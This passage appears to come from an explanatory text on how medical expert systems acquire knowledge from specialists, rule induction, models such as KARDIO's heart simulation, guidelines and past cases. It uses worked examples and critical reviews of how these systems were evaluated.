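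### When no specialist reads the reports

Pathology laboratories suit the method unusually well. Reports arrive all day in a standard format, and most of what the pathologist needs is on the screen, so a wrong comment is often obvious within seconds. By contrast, an infectious-disease specialist who decides to watch and wait may not find out for weeks whether that was right, and much of the specialist's reasoning is never entered in a database.

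Even in a laboratory, rules for rare conditions take a long time to refine. At 500 reports a day, a pattern that occurs once in 50,000 reports turns up about every 100 days. If its comment needs four corrections, the last will come after more than a year. One advantage of low volume is that pathologists tend to keep reading every report in small specialist fields, where automatic release would save them little time.

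The greater difficulty arises in a hospital with no pathologist to object to wrong comments. Its family doctors receive the comments because they lack a pathologist's expertise, so they cannot be expected to correct them. The system would therefore keep its original rules, including any that were wrong.

In 2000, Pacific Knowledge Systems planned to supply "seed" knowledge bases on subjects such as diabetes and anaemia to laboratories without their own experts. Edwards told Skjei that teaching hospitals would help to build them. A laboratory that received one would still need someone to notice where its patients differed from the teaching hospital's. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, said of laboratory rule software in general that many laboratories, particularly smaller ones, had bought it but never put any rules into use, because it was complicated and took too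 much work.

Specialists at a central laboratory can also correct comments for hospitals that have no specialists, provided that the samples or results reach the laboratory and the specialists have time to read the comments. Seegene, a large Korean laboratory, uses ripple-down rules to provide diagnostic reports for about 200 small hospitals.

Software can also help identify the reports that most need a specialist's attention. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system should detect cases beyond its competence and request help. Richards describes one version that recorded the range of findings seen with each comment and warned the pathologist when a new report fell outside that range. The developers had to add filters to suppress pointless warnings, such as those about ovulation in male patients. A good filter would let one pathologist oversee many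 more reports, but warnings are of little use in a hospital where nobody is qualified to act on them.

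## How KARDIO derived rules from a computer model of the heart

A pathologist who uses ripple-down rules has to give a reason for each correction. Rule induction requires even less explanation, because the specialist only diagnoses a series of patients and a program works out rules that reproduce the diagnoses. In the 1980s, researchers in Ljubljana used induction to build KARDIO, a program for diagnosing disorders of the heart's rhythm. The cases that induction normally requires did not exist, so the researchers took theirs from a computer model of the heart instead of from patients.

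### Eight patients and one split

The table shows eight invented patients, all with small red blood cells. A haematologist has diagnosed iron deficiency in five of them and thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, in the other three.

| Patient | Ferritin below 30? | Active inflammation? | Over 50? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Iron deficiency |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Iron deficiency |
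| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Iron deficiency |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Iron deficiency |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Iron deficiency |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Thalassaemia trait |
| 7 | No | No | No | Thalassaemia trait |
| 8 | No | No | No | Thalassaemia trait |

The program looks for the finding that best separates the two diagnoses. A common way to measure this starts from entropy, which describes how mixed a group is:

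Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group with a particular diagnosis, and the sum runs over all the diagnoses. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same diagnosis and 1 if two diagnoses are equally common. The information gain of a finding is the drop in entropy when the program splits the group by that finding:

Gain = entropy of the whole group − Σ (nᵥ / n) × entropy of subgroup v

where n is the number of patients in the group and nᵥ the number in each subgroup. For the eight patients together:

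Entropy = −(5/8) log₂(5/8) − (3/8) log₂(3/8) = 0.954

The four patients with low ferritin all have iron deficiency, so their entropy is 0. Of the other four, one has iron deficiency and three have thalassaemia trait, which gives 0.811. Therefore:

Gain from ferritin = 0.954 − (4/8 × 0 + 4/8 × 0.811) = 0.55

The same calculation gives 0.20 for inflammation and 0.05 for age, so the program splits the patients by ferritin. It then repeats the calculation for the four whose ferritin is not low, and finds that inflammation separates patient 5 from the rest. The result is a decision tree, and each path through it is a rule:

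- *If the ferritin is below 30, then conclude iron deficiency.*
- *If the ferritin is 30 or more and the patient has active inflammation, then conclude iron deficiency.*
- *If the ferritin is 30 or more and the patient has no active inflammation, then conclude thalassaemia trait.*

The rule about inflammation covers the exception that the haematologist in the earlier example forgot to mention. The program could find it because the haematologist had diagnosed patient 5 correctly and someone had recorded the inflammation. But the rule rests on one patient and is too broad. Inflammation can cause anaemia with small cells by itself, and the rule would produce a wrong diagnosis of iron deficiency for such a patient.

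The induction program ID3 builds trees in this way. *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine*, by Lavrač and Mozetič, describes a descendant of ID3 called ASSISTANT, which can handle missing data and split a measurement such as ferritin into two ranges. Because medical records contain mistakes, ASSISTANT also prunes branches that seem unreliable. Pruning generally made the trees more accurate on new patients. However, the table doesn't show whether patient 5 is a genuine exception or a recording error, so pruning could also remove the rule about inflammation.

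### Induced rules against specialists

The soybean study mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that induction can outperform interviews. Michalski and Chilausky found that rules induced by a program called AQ11 matched plant pathologists' diagnoses better than the pathologists' stated rules did. Programs of the AQ family produce rules without first building a decision tree. They search for a simple description that fits the cases of one disease and excludes the others.

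The result is what one would expect if some of the pathologists' knowledge was tacit. But as Musen points out, the standard was the pathologists' own diagnoses, so a rule that copied a pathologist's mistake would have counted as correct. The study therefore does not show that the induced rules were better at identifying the actual disease. The result was also difficult to check later. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email from a researcher who had examined the data, discusses differences between the published paper and two later copies of the data.

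Lavrač and Mozetič report tests on three sets of medical records. For each set, ASSISTANT derived rules from a random 70% of the patients, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 30%. They did this four times and averaged the results.

| Task | Patients | ASSISTANT correct | Specialists correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether breast cancer would return within five years | 286 | 72% | 64% |
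| Finding where a cancer started, among 22 sites | 339 | 46% | 42% |
| Choosing among four diagnoses from lymph-node examinations | 148 | 77% | 85% (estimate) |

Lavrač and Mozetič conclude that induction performed at the level of specialists, but the breast-cancer result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The disease returned in about 30% of patients, so always predicting no recurrence would have been right about 70% of the time. The five specialists did worse than that, perhaps because they worked from nine recorded facts instead of examining patients. In the lymph-node task, nobody tested the doctors or verified the diagnoses, and the 85% accuracy given for specialists is their own estimate.

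### Cases, labels and columns

Induction needs many cases for each diagnosis. The 339 cancer patients were spread over 22 sites, so 70% of them averages only about 11 per site, and the rarer sites would have had fewer. No hospital could assemble enough cases of the diseases that INTERNIST-1's contributors knew only from reports of single patients.

Someone also has to label each case with the correct diagnosis. Doctors could label the breast-cancer records by outcome, because they knew five years after the operation whether the disease had returned. For many other conditions, a specialist has to judge. If a haematologist needs four minutes to read a record and decide on a diagnosis, 300 records take 20 hours, about as long as Blue-Box's residents spent on all 200 of its rules. If a colleague labels the same records as a check, the total is 40 hours. Labelling is still easier to fit around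 seeing patients than interviews are, and it takes no extra work where doctors have already recorded reliable diagnoses.

Choosing the findings is a subtler problem. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield examined Expert-Ease, a commercial program based on ID3, and argued that the findings are perhaps the most crucial input and that the program cannot help choose them. If nobody had recorded inflammation for the eight patients, the program would have split the second group by age, the only column left. Bloomfield cites a more extreme case from another critic, Fox, in which every patient has a different age. Age then separates the diagnoses in the records perfectly but may predict nothing about the next patient.

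A specialist would notice that age was irrelevant, but might accept a more plausible finding that was equally useless. Bloomfield also doubted that specialists who cannot explain their decisions can choose representative cases. The choice matters because adding one case sometimes made Expert-Ease produce a very different tree, which tested findings that the old one had ignored.

Even with the right findings, the program may be unable to express the rule. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten pairs of numbers, X and Y, each labelled according to whether the two were equal. It could compare each number only with a cut-off, so it divided the range into patches of "yes" and "no" and never found the rule "X equals Y". A doctor checking whether a hormone level has risen since the last visit is also comparing two numbers. For this reason, PEIRS's builders had given its pathologist the net change in each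 result, and somebody preparing cases for induction would have to add a similar column.

Bloomfield accepted that induction works well where people know every possible case in advance, as in some chess endings. Hospital records never cover every possible case. KARDIO's builders instead generated a complete set of cases.

### Disorders that nobody had catalogued

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave appears when an impulse spreads through the upper chambers, the atria. A sharper peak, the QRS complex, follows when the impulse reaches the lower chambers, the ventricles. Arrhythmias, or disorders of the heart's rhythm, change the shape, rate or order of these waves.

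A user described the ECG trace to KARDIO by choosing from menus, for example "rhythm regular" and "rate between 60 and 100". The program then listed the arrhythmias that could have produced the trace.

*An Experiment in Automatic Synthesis of Expert Knowledge through Qualitative Modelling* (Mozetič, Bratko and Lavrač) reports that the KARDIO team and its cardiologists took about three months to write down the ECG patterns of 26 single arrhythmias. But a patient can have several arrhythmias at once, and the number of mathematically possible combinations exceeded 100,000. Medical books did not cover these combinations systematically, and *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency in KARDIO* (Mozetič and Pfahringer, 1992) explains that no simple rule gives the ECG of a combination from the ECGs of the single disorders.

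This differs from the problem of tacit knowledge because nobody had the full catalogue, so better questioning could not have drawn it out of cardiologists. Keravnou writes in *Book reviews*, about the ECG features of combined arrhythmias, "This knowledge simply does not exist". The cardiologists did know how the parts of the heart's electrical system behave, and the team could build on that.

### Running the model

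The team represented the heart as a network of generators that produce impulses, conductors that carry or block them, and summators that combine impulses when they meet. The model then translates the result into ECG features. It is qualitative, so it describes an impulse in words, such as "regular, at 60 to 100 a minute", instead of calculating voltages. A numerical model would have needed measurements that doctors could not practically make in each patient.

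Suppose the heart's natural pacemaker is working but a complete block stops its impulses from reaching the ventricles, where a slower back-up generator has taken over. In the model, the pacemaker's impulses spread through the atria and produce regular P waves, then stop at the block. The back-up generator produces regular QRS complexes at its own rate. The predicted ECG therefore has two regular rhythms with no fixed relation between them.

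The team ran the model on every combination of single arrhythmias and used constraints to discard most of them. One constraint, for example, was that two faulty generators could each keep up a permanent rhythm only if a complete block separated them. Some of the discarded combinations occur in patients, but they do not show on an ordinary ECG and doctors never consider them. The run described by Mozetič and colleagues took less than six minutes of computer time.

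Lavrač, Bratko and colleagues (1985), in *KARDIO-E*, describe two versions of the resulting knowledge base:

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Single arrhythmias in the model | 25 | 30 |
| Possible arrhythmias, single and combined | 587 | 2,419 |
| Rules linking arrhythmias to ECG patterns | 587 | 8,314 |
| Separate ECG descriptions covered | Not given | 140,966 |

The revised list took up more than five megabytes, which was unwieldy at the time. The model itself was tiny, but it ran easily only from an arrhythmia to its ECG, and doctors need to go from the ECG to the arrhythmia. Mozetič and Pfahringer tested a reduced version with 943 arrhythmias and found that running the model in reverse took about a second per ECG, compared with 0.08 seconds for compact rules.

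### Compressing the list

The team made the compact rules by induction. It treated the arrhythmias and their ECG patterns as cases and gave them to NEWGEM, another program of the AQ family. In plainer English, one of the resulting rules reads:

*If some P waves have no QRS complex after them, then either conduction from the atria to the ventricles is failing intermittently, or that conduction is normal and the atria are fluttering or fibrillating.*

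Thousands of entries on the list share this feature, and the rule replaces them with a short description of what they have in common. To reach a diagnosis, the program finds the arrhythmias compatible with each feature of the patient's ECG and keeps those compatible with every feature. The diagnostic rules took up 25 kilobytes, about 0.5% of the size of the list.

In the anaemia example, the program had only eight patients from which to guess about new ones. KARDIO's list contained every case that the model allowed, so the induction program could shorten it without guessing about unseen patients. With a few additional rules, the compact version was logically equivalent to the full list. Any mistakes in it therefore had to come from the model, the constraints or the words available for describing an ECG.

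A complete list can also reveal possibilities that a doctor might miss. Mozetič and Pfahringer give the example of an ECG with a fast rhythm, abnormal P waves and an unusually short gap between each P wave and its QRS complex. The program finds two explanations. Both include a rapid rhythm from the atria and extra beats, but one also includes LGL syndrome, in which impulses reach the ventricles too quickly. That diagnosis is potentially more dangerous and might require different treatment.

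The rules did not always match textbook descriptions. For the complete block described above, NEWGEM's rule predicts regular QRS complexes that are independent of the P waves. The textbook descriptions that Lavrač and Mozetič print beside it add that the ventricles beat slowly. The rule probably omits this because the model also allows a block in a patient whose ventricles beat fast for another reason. A doctor may find the textbook version more useful, since it describes the usual patient.

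### What the cardiologists supplied and checked

The cardiologists helped describe the single arrhythmias and advised the team while it built the model. Nearly all their work counts toward M, the term for time spent on the task model in the sum introduced earlier. Adding the 8,314 rules then took computer time, including 40 hours to compress the reduced version, but hardly any specialist time per rule. Mozetič and colleagues do not report how many hours the model took to build, so KARDIO's total effort cannot be compared with that of SACON or CLOT.

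Three cardiologists tested the original version on 36 ECGs from clinical practice, comparing its diagnoses with their own, and found several deficiencies. The team changed the terms for describing an ECG, added five single arrhythmias, corrected the model and regenerated the whole knowledge base. With hand-written rules, engineers would have had to find and edit every rule that the changes affected.

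Two cardiologists on the project predicted that the revised version could correctly identify about 95% of rhythm disturbances in routine check-ups, and 75% in patients whom family doctors had referred to a cardiologist. Doctors would most want help with the referred patients, for whom the predicted accuracy was lower.

If the model contains an error, every rule derived from it may contain the same error, and induction will preserve it. In a notice accompanying the *KARDIO* software, Mozetic (1992) warned that expert cardiologists did not unanimously agree that the model was correct. Checking the model was at least manageable. Keravnou counts 35 general rules in the later version, supported by more specific facts about the parts, and a cardiologist could read those far more easily than 8,314 rules.

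KARDIO also needed someone to describe each ECG, and a user who misread the P waves would get the wrong list of diagnoses. The team planned to connect the program to an automatic ECG analyser, but the analysers of the time had difficulty recognising P waves.

The method suits subjects in which people understand the parts well but the combinations are too numerous to list. Another group used it to diagnose faults in a satellite's power supply, which engineers had designed and could therefore model. The causes of many diseases, by contrast, are much less clear. The Ljubljana group also tried to reduce the modelling work, using a program that proposed how each part behaved from examples and asked the user to confirm corrections. The program reconstructed much of the heart model, but the team already knew the answer, as Musen's group had when it used PROTÉGÉ to rebuild OPAL.

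### Joining specialists' rules to past cases

When specialists can supply only part of a model, records of past patients may fill in the rest. *Clinical Decision Support System Based on Hybrid Knowledge Modeling* (Ali, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do this at a South Korean hospital for patients on dialysis, whose failing kidneys disturb the balance of minerals in their blood and bones. Doctors try to keep calcium, phosphate and parathyroid hormone within target ranges, but a drug that corrects one can push another out of range. Guidelines give the targets but don't detail which drugs to use or at what doses.

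The clinicians supplied general knowledge about which drugs suit which patients, and knowledge engineers turned it into a partial model. The system uses this model to divide past cases into groups and find those relevant to a new patient. It then narrows down the relevant cases using an indicator of whether those patients improved. Finally, it adapts the doses from the remaining cases using the clinicians' rules and a statistical measure of how widely the doses varied. The clinicians therefore did not have to state a dose for every situation.

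The system's recommended doses agreed with routine practice 78.27% of the time. As in the soybean study, the standard was what specialists had actually decided. That standard is doubtful here because, as Ali and colleagues note, more than half of dialysis patients do not reach the recommended ranges. Some of the doses that differed from routine practice may therefore have been better, and some that matched it may have been wrong. A stronger test would follow patients' blood results after their doctors had used the advice.

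The agreement rate also does not show how much the past cases contributed. Ali and colleagues describe a system for thyroid nodules that Yu and colleagues built only from guidelines and specialists' knowledge. It agreed with routine practice in 78.9% of 483 patients. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the similar figures show that a high agreement rate does not require a hybrid method.

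In a heart-failure project that Ali and colleagues also summarise, Choi and colleagues tested the combination more directly. They derived one decision tree from patients' records and another from a specialist, then merged the two. The merged tree diagnosed heart failure more accurately than either original tree.

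## Projects with little access to specialists

Jack Myers spent much of his later career on INTERNIST-1, and PUFF's lung physiologist contributed nearly 50 hours. Many builders cannot get even that much of a specialist's time. They have to choose which questions to ask a specialist and answer the rest from another source, usually a published guideline. Some have written out their questions for specialists to answer when they had time, and others have brought many doctors together for a short period.

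### Twenty hours of goodwill

Cincinnati Children's Hospital in Ohio built CHRISTINE to help doctors choose drugs for patients with epilepsy or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One aim was to help community paediatricians who lacked the hospital's expertise. The hospital had plenty of specialists, but they were busy.

Pestian, Spencer and colleagues (2009), in *Personalizing Drug Selection Using Advanced Clinical Decision Support*, describe a set of questions in which experts rated each drug for different groups of patients. With six age groups, two sexes and ten drugs, one overall rating for each combination comes to 120 ratings. But an overall rating gives no reason for preferring a drug. The team wanted CHRISTINE to explain its choices, so the experts had to rate drugs separately on considerations such as their effects on the heart or on hormones. With 50 considerations, the worst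 case is:

50 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 6,000 ratings

Completing the questions took about 20 hours. If the experts had made all 6,000 ratings separately in that time, they would have had 12 seconds for each, so they presumably answered many for several groups at once.

Blue-Box's residents had spent about as long in total, but they did so within two months. CHRISTINE's team relied on colleagues' goodwill, and a doctor who can spare one hour a week needs about five months to contribute 20 hours. Pestian and colleagues write that the resulting delay would be "unacceptable in a production environment", and recommend some form of incentive. They do not report how many colleagues completed the questions.

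The team saved specialist time on genetics. Some genes affect how quickly a patient breaks down a drug, and therefore the right dose. The hospital's genetics laboratory had already applied its own procedures to more than 5,000 patients, so the team could copy those procedures into the program. CHRISTINE's results matched the laboratory's on all 40 test cases.

The test of the drug recommendations was much weaker. One expert chose drugs for ten known patients, and CHRISTINE's recommendations matched every time. A system that matched the expert's choices for only 75% of all patients would still have about a 6% chance of matching on all ten (0.75¹⁰).

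After the team had built CHRISTINE, a specialist still reviewed each result before sending it to the patient's doctor. The sum introduced earlier omits this work, which grows with the number of patients. If each review took five minutes, 1,000 patients a year would require 83 specialist hours, about four times as long as the original questions took.

### Eighteen doctors and four conditions

D'Agapeyeff, who worked at the British software company Expertech, recalls in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that the company persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. General practitioners are easier to find than specialists, and they probably see more patients with routine conditions. The 18 doctors worked from their own experience. D'Agapeyeff distrusted printed accounts of how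 people make decisions, which he thought could be rationalisations.

By the end of the weekend, the doctors concluded that they could agree on draft knowledge bases once they had explicit rules to discuss. D'Agapeyeff took this to suggest that elicitation need not be a serious problem if people are motivated. But he described the drafts as "far from complete" and reported no test of them. His company also sold software for building expert systems.

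The weekend saved calendar time but not person-hours. If each doctor worked 16 hours, the total was 288 hours, or 72 for each condition, which is more than PUFF's physiologist spent on the whole prototype.

D'Agapeyeff later adopted a more economical practice in which an engineer drafted rules with one expert, sometimes starting from a junior colleague's version, and other experts then criticised the draft. He had found that nearly everyone is better at criticising rules than at creating them. If the best expert was unwilling, he preferred a committed second-rate one to an engineer who filled the gaps alone, because an organisation has no way to judge an engineer's guesses. In the CLOT project, a medical student had stood in for an expert in this way.

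Reviewers may still miss what a draft leaves out. In one business project, the engineers regularly asked their experts whether the list of transactions was complete, but an engineer first heard of "blue widgets" from a chance remark late in the project.

### One guideline sentence as a rule

The people who write a clinical guideline have usually read the research and argued over the wording, so a builder who uses it gets many hours of specialist work at no cost. Here is an invented guideline sentence about iron deficiency:

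*In adults with anaemia, a low ferritin confirms iron deficiency, but consider the diagnosis at higher levels if there is significant inflammation.*

An engineer might turn it into two rules, with the gaps marked in brackets:

- *If the patient is an adult with anaemia (below what haemoglobin?), and the ferritin is low (below what level?), then conclude iron deficiency.*
- *If the patient is an adult with anaemia, and there is significant inflammation (shown by which test, and how recently?), and the ferritin is higher (up to what level?), then consider iron deficiency (and do what?).*

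The sentence includes the exception for inflammation that the haematologist in the earlier example forgot to mention. It therefore replaces some of what an interviewer would struggle to get. Filling the gaps takes several kinds of knowledge:

| Gap | Who or what could fill it |
|---|---|
| The cut-offs for anaemia and low ferritin | Another part of the guideline, or the laboratory's normal ranges |
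| The meaning of "significant inflammation" | A specialist, who has to choose a test and a level |
| The upper limit for ferritin in these patients | A specialist, or a study of patients with both conditions |
| The action that "consider" calls for | A specialist and the clinic's doctors, who might repeat the test, try iron tablets or refer the patient |
| What to do if nobody has measured ferritin | Someone who knows which tests the clinic can order |

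A haematologist could probably answer the specialist questions among these in an hour, but would need much longer to describe the whole subject from scratch. Without a haematologist, the engineer has to guess the answers.

Real guidelines contain similar gaps. The builders of the 2014 system *Lung Cancer Assistant* extracted 84 treatment rules from four British, European and American guidelines. Some of the rules depended on terms such as "operable" and "suitable for concurrent radiotherapy", which the clinicians on the team had to interpret. Deciding whether a tumour is operable may be the hardest part of the case, and a rule that leaves this decision to the user gives little help to a doctor without a surgeon's experience.

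Even precise guidelines need adapting for use in software. STOPP is a list of prescriptions that may be unsuitable for older people, and its criteria already resemble rules. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* (2017) reports that researchers could write computable definitions for most of the criteria, but they had to choose the diagnosis codes themselves because STOPP did not specify any. They also dropped several rules because the software could not read the necessary data, a problem that more time with a specialist would not have solved.

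A highly structured source can replace most of the interviewing. *DIEN Expert System Version 1 to formulate nursing diagnoses* describes a 2025 system whose builders used a script to copy a published classification from a website. They obtained 265 diagnoses and more than 5,200 links to patients' characteristics and related factors. But the links do not indicate how strongly a characteristic supports a diagnosis, and QMR's contributors had still needed senior clinicians to judge that.

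### The order of questions in a headache clinic

The International Classification of Headache Disorders gives criteria for each type of headache. Attacks of ordinary migraine, for example, must last 4 to 72 hours and have certain other features. A team in China wanted to turn the classification into a system for general practitioners because a survey there had found that only 13.8% of people with migraine had a correct diagnosis.

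Dong, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of a guideline-based decision support system*, explain that the classification does not give an overall procedure for reaching a diagnosis. Headache specialists therefore drew flowcharts from their own experience. The finished system checks for warning signs, such as a sudden onset, of a tumour, a stroke or an infection before considering migraine and similar disorders. Engineers translated the flowcharts into a formal model, and a program generated the rules from it. Both groups could read a flowchart, so the specialists did not have to learn the formal language. Dong and colleagues do not report how many specialists drew the flowcharts or how long it took.

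The team tested the system on 543 patients at a headache centre in Beijing. Doctors who did not know the criteria entered the symptoms, and two headache specialists reviewed the same information and made the final diagnosis. The system's diagnosis matched the specialists' for 98% of the 351 patients with a definite type of migraine or tension-type headache. It matched for only 62% of the 105 patients with "probable" migraine or "probable" tension-type headache, whose symptoms do not fully meet the criteria.

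The 98% mainly shows that the team had translated the criteria correctly, since the specialists presumably used the same classification. The patients with probable diagnoses were a better test of clinical judgement. One patient had headaches that resembled migraine but lasted less than four hours and came back seasonally, as cluster headaches often do. According to Dong and colleagues, specialists use their experience to diagnose patients whose symptoms overlap.

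The team then went back to specialists for more of that experience, this time as diagnosed cases. For *A clinical decision support system for the diagnosis of probable migraine*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected the cases of 676 past patients with one of the two probable diagnoses. A three-member panel screened the cases, and the program compared each new patient with them. *Verification of a clinical decision support system* (2023) describes a later version that used rules for patients with typical symptoms and past cases for those whose headaches were harder to tell apart.

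### Contradictory rules for hepatitis

*Adaptive Learning Expert System for Diagnosis and Management of Viral Hepatitis* (Agizew, 2019) describes a system to help general physicians and nurses in Ethiopia diagnose and manage chronic hepatitis B and C. Agizew interviewed internists at St. Paul Hospital and used guidelines, manuals and articles. The paper does not give the number of internists or the hours they spent, or distinguish the knowledge they supplied from what came from the documents. Agizew writes that Ethiopia had no strategy for managing viral hepatitis, and the only national clinical guideline in the paper's reference list is India's.

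Agizew reports no test of the system's advice, and the printed rules suggest that it needed one. They use two blood tests, one for a protein on the surface of the hepatitis B virus and one for an antibody against its core. A positive result is called "reactive". For a patient with jaundice, two of the rules amount to:

- *If the surface protein test is non-reactive, then the patient has hepatitis B.*
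- *If the surface protein test is non-reactive and the core antibody test is non-reactive, then the patient does not have hepatitis B.*

A patient with two non-reactive tests meets the conditions of both rules and gets opposite answers. The first rule may be missing a condition that the antibody test be reactive. With that condition the rule would make sense, because at one stage of a recent infection the surface protein is undetectable and the antibody is the main evidence. Another printed rule, meant to combine three simpler ones, requires the surface protein test to be both reactive and non-reactive, so no patient could satisfy it as written.

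An internist could probably correct these rules in minutes, but someone has to notice the conflict first. The checker that Suwa and colleagues built in 1982 looked for this kind of conflict without a specialist's help. When specialists are scarce, engineers can run such checks beforehand and ask the specialists only to decide how to resolve the conflicts.

Agizew designed the system so that specialists could add missing rules while it was running, without an engineer. This resembles ripple-down rules, but Agizew does not describe checking new rules against earlier patients. Agizew names the interviews as a difficulty and recommends looking for further knowledge in data.

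### A children's algorithm for five countries

In Kenya, 4,908 of the 12,792 registered doctors were specialists in 2021, according to *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems* (2025). More than 60% of the specialists worked in the private sector. More than 68% practised in four fields, including paediatrics, which left fewer than 1,600 for all other fields in a country of about 49 million people. The study also gives a density of 0.42 specialists per 10,000 people, but its other figures imply about one per 10,000, which is still low.

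ePOCT+ is a tablet program that guides a clinician, usually a nurse or other health worker who is not a doctor, through a sick child's consultation. A mostly Swiss and African team adapted it for Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda, Senegal and India. Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) based it on earlier programs of this kind and on the World Health Organization's booklets on childhood illness, and added further conditions from national guidelines. In *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, they report that turning the text into yes-or-no decisions required "considerable interpretation".

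The team limited what it asked of each country's specialists. A small group drafted the version for Tanzania, and 13 clinicians from six institutions reviewed it. The team then adapted that version for the other four countries. National panels reviewed each version and focused their discussions on parts such as new material and passages that had needed a lot of interpretation. In Tanzania and Rwanda, each panel member gave an opinion on these parts before the group discussed them and voted. Tan and colleagues do not report how many hours this took.

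Front-line health workers supplied knowledge that specialists might have lacked. The team asked 30 of them in Tanzania which signs they could realistically check. Partly because of their replies, the team left out capillary refill time, which is how long colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses it. This sign is a good predictor of which children will become seriously ill, so a hospital paediatrician might well have insisted on it.

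Trials in clinics revealed other gaps. When a child arrived with convulsions, the clinician put the tablet aside and gave the wrong type and dose of antibiotic, so the team added an emergency button. The team also added alternatives for drugs that were out of stock. Before the main studies began, it had tried the program on more than 500 desk-based cases and in more than 2,000 consultations.

*A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (2024) reports that in Tanzania, the ePOCT+ program raised by 15% the average proportion of important symptoms and signs that clinicians checked in children, but that this proportion remained low. Even a well-reviewed rule is of little use if clinicians do not collect the findings it depends on. In Rwanda, the program also called for blood tests and oxygen measurements that primary care there does not normally offer to children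 (*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, 2026), so a health centre would need the equipment as well as the rules.

### Work that remains in a rich institution

Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, had far more resources than any of these projects, including specialists, a long record of research on decision support, and knowledge engineers who were mostly nurses, pharmacists and physicians. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the ten programs that these engineers used to write and manage more than 7,000 rules for reminders and drug warnings.

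Much of the work came after the specialists had agreed on a rule. They approved its specification on a shared platform, and an engineer then entered it by hand into one of the ten programs. Someone also had to define the terms. For example, women who have had a total hysterectomy do not need reminders about cervical screening, but women who have had a partial one may, so specialists had to approve the list of procedures that would switch the reminder off.

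Sensible rules could also conflict. One program contained drug doses for elderly patients, and another contained doses for patients with poor kidney function. When both applied to an elderly patient with poor kidneys, an engineer had to consult specialists and decide which rule to use. Zhou and colleagues expected a single shared program to help find such conflicts but not eliminate them.

The number of possible conflicts between rules grows faster than the number of rules. Fifty rules form 1,225 possible pairs, and 7,000 form about 24.5 million. Most of these pairs concern unrelated subjects, but someone still has to find the ones that might conflict. The engineers also had to spend a lot of time inventing test patients, and they often moved finished rules into the live system by hand.

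Zhou and colleagues describe engineers as scarce at most institutions. If the main developer of a rule-writing program left, the institution could lose the knowledge of how it worked. The study relied on informal meetings with staff at one institution and did not measure how many hours each task took. It still shows that a hospital with enough specialists can be short of people to maintain their rules.

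### Relying on a few people

Even at Partners, a few people's judgement could affect many patients. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes how the group developed its dosing rules for patients with poor kidney function. A panel that included a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a general internist reviewed the drugs on the hospital's list, using the literature as a guide. Partners later used the rules in 36 primary care practices with 1,718 prescribers, so an unusually cautious kidney specialist could have skewed the advice they all received.

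Small panels of experts are still common. *Development of artificial intelligence and multi-sensor-based dexterity assessment system* (2025) describes a system that assesses hand movement using rules from two physicians and three physiotherapists. The rules compare a patient's times on a disc-moving task with normal limits. Measuring a few hundred healthy people would probably be a more reliable way to set such limits than asking five experts, and would take less of the experts' time.

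Measurement is less help with forgotten exceptions, and there a second or third specialist can add a lot. Suppose that each specialist mentions 30% of the important exceptions, about the share of the subject that each geology student covered in the experiment described earlier. If what each one remembers does not depend on the others, the share that k specialists mention between them is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ᵏ

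| Specialists | Share of exceptions mentioned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |

Specialists who trained together will tend to forget the same things, so the real gain is probably smaller. This is a reason to look for the second specialist at another hospital. An outsider can also expose differences in judgement, as PUFF's outside physiologist did.

### Rules carried to another setting

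The kidney rules were also used for outpatients, although the panel had written them for hospital inpatients. Doctors can repeat an inpatient's kidney tests every day, but an outpatient's latest result may be months old. A rule that is safe on a ward may therefore rely on out-of-date information in a clinic.

Few developers have tested whether their rules work at other clinics. Alder, Michel and colleagues (2014), in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, found 25 systems for diagnosing diseases of the joints and related tissues. Researchers had tested only three of them in a clinical setting independent of the developers. At outside clinics, RHEUMA correctly diagnosed 89% of 51 patients and CADIAG 48% of 54. CADIAG was counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The review gives no comparable figure from CADIAG's home clinic, so difficult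 patients may partly explain its low score. But Alder and colleagues also note that data on rheumatic diseases and the findings associated with them vary greatly between regions and ethnic groups.

Accuracy can fall in a new setting even if the rules work exactly as before. At the Beijing headache centre, 30 of the 543 patients had cluster headache, a rare disorder that causes bouts of severe pain around one eye. The system identified 27 of them and wrongly gave the diagnosis to two other patients, so 27 of its 29 cluster diagnoses, or 93%, were correct. Suppose that general practitioners use the system for 10,000 patients with headaches, of whom only 20 have cluster headache. If it detects the same share of true cases and makes false diagnoses at the same rate, then:

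Correct diagnoses = 20 × 27/30 = 18

False diagnoses = 9,980 × 2/513 = 39

Share correct = 18 / (18 + 39) = 32%

About two-thirds of the patients with this diagnosis would not have the disorder. The figure of 20 is invented, but a specialist centre probably sees many more patients with rare headaches than a general practice does. Dong and colleagues intended the system for general practitioners and recognised that it still needed testing in primary care.

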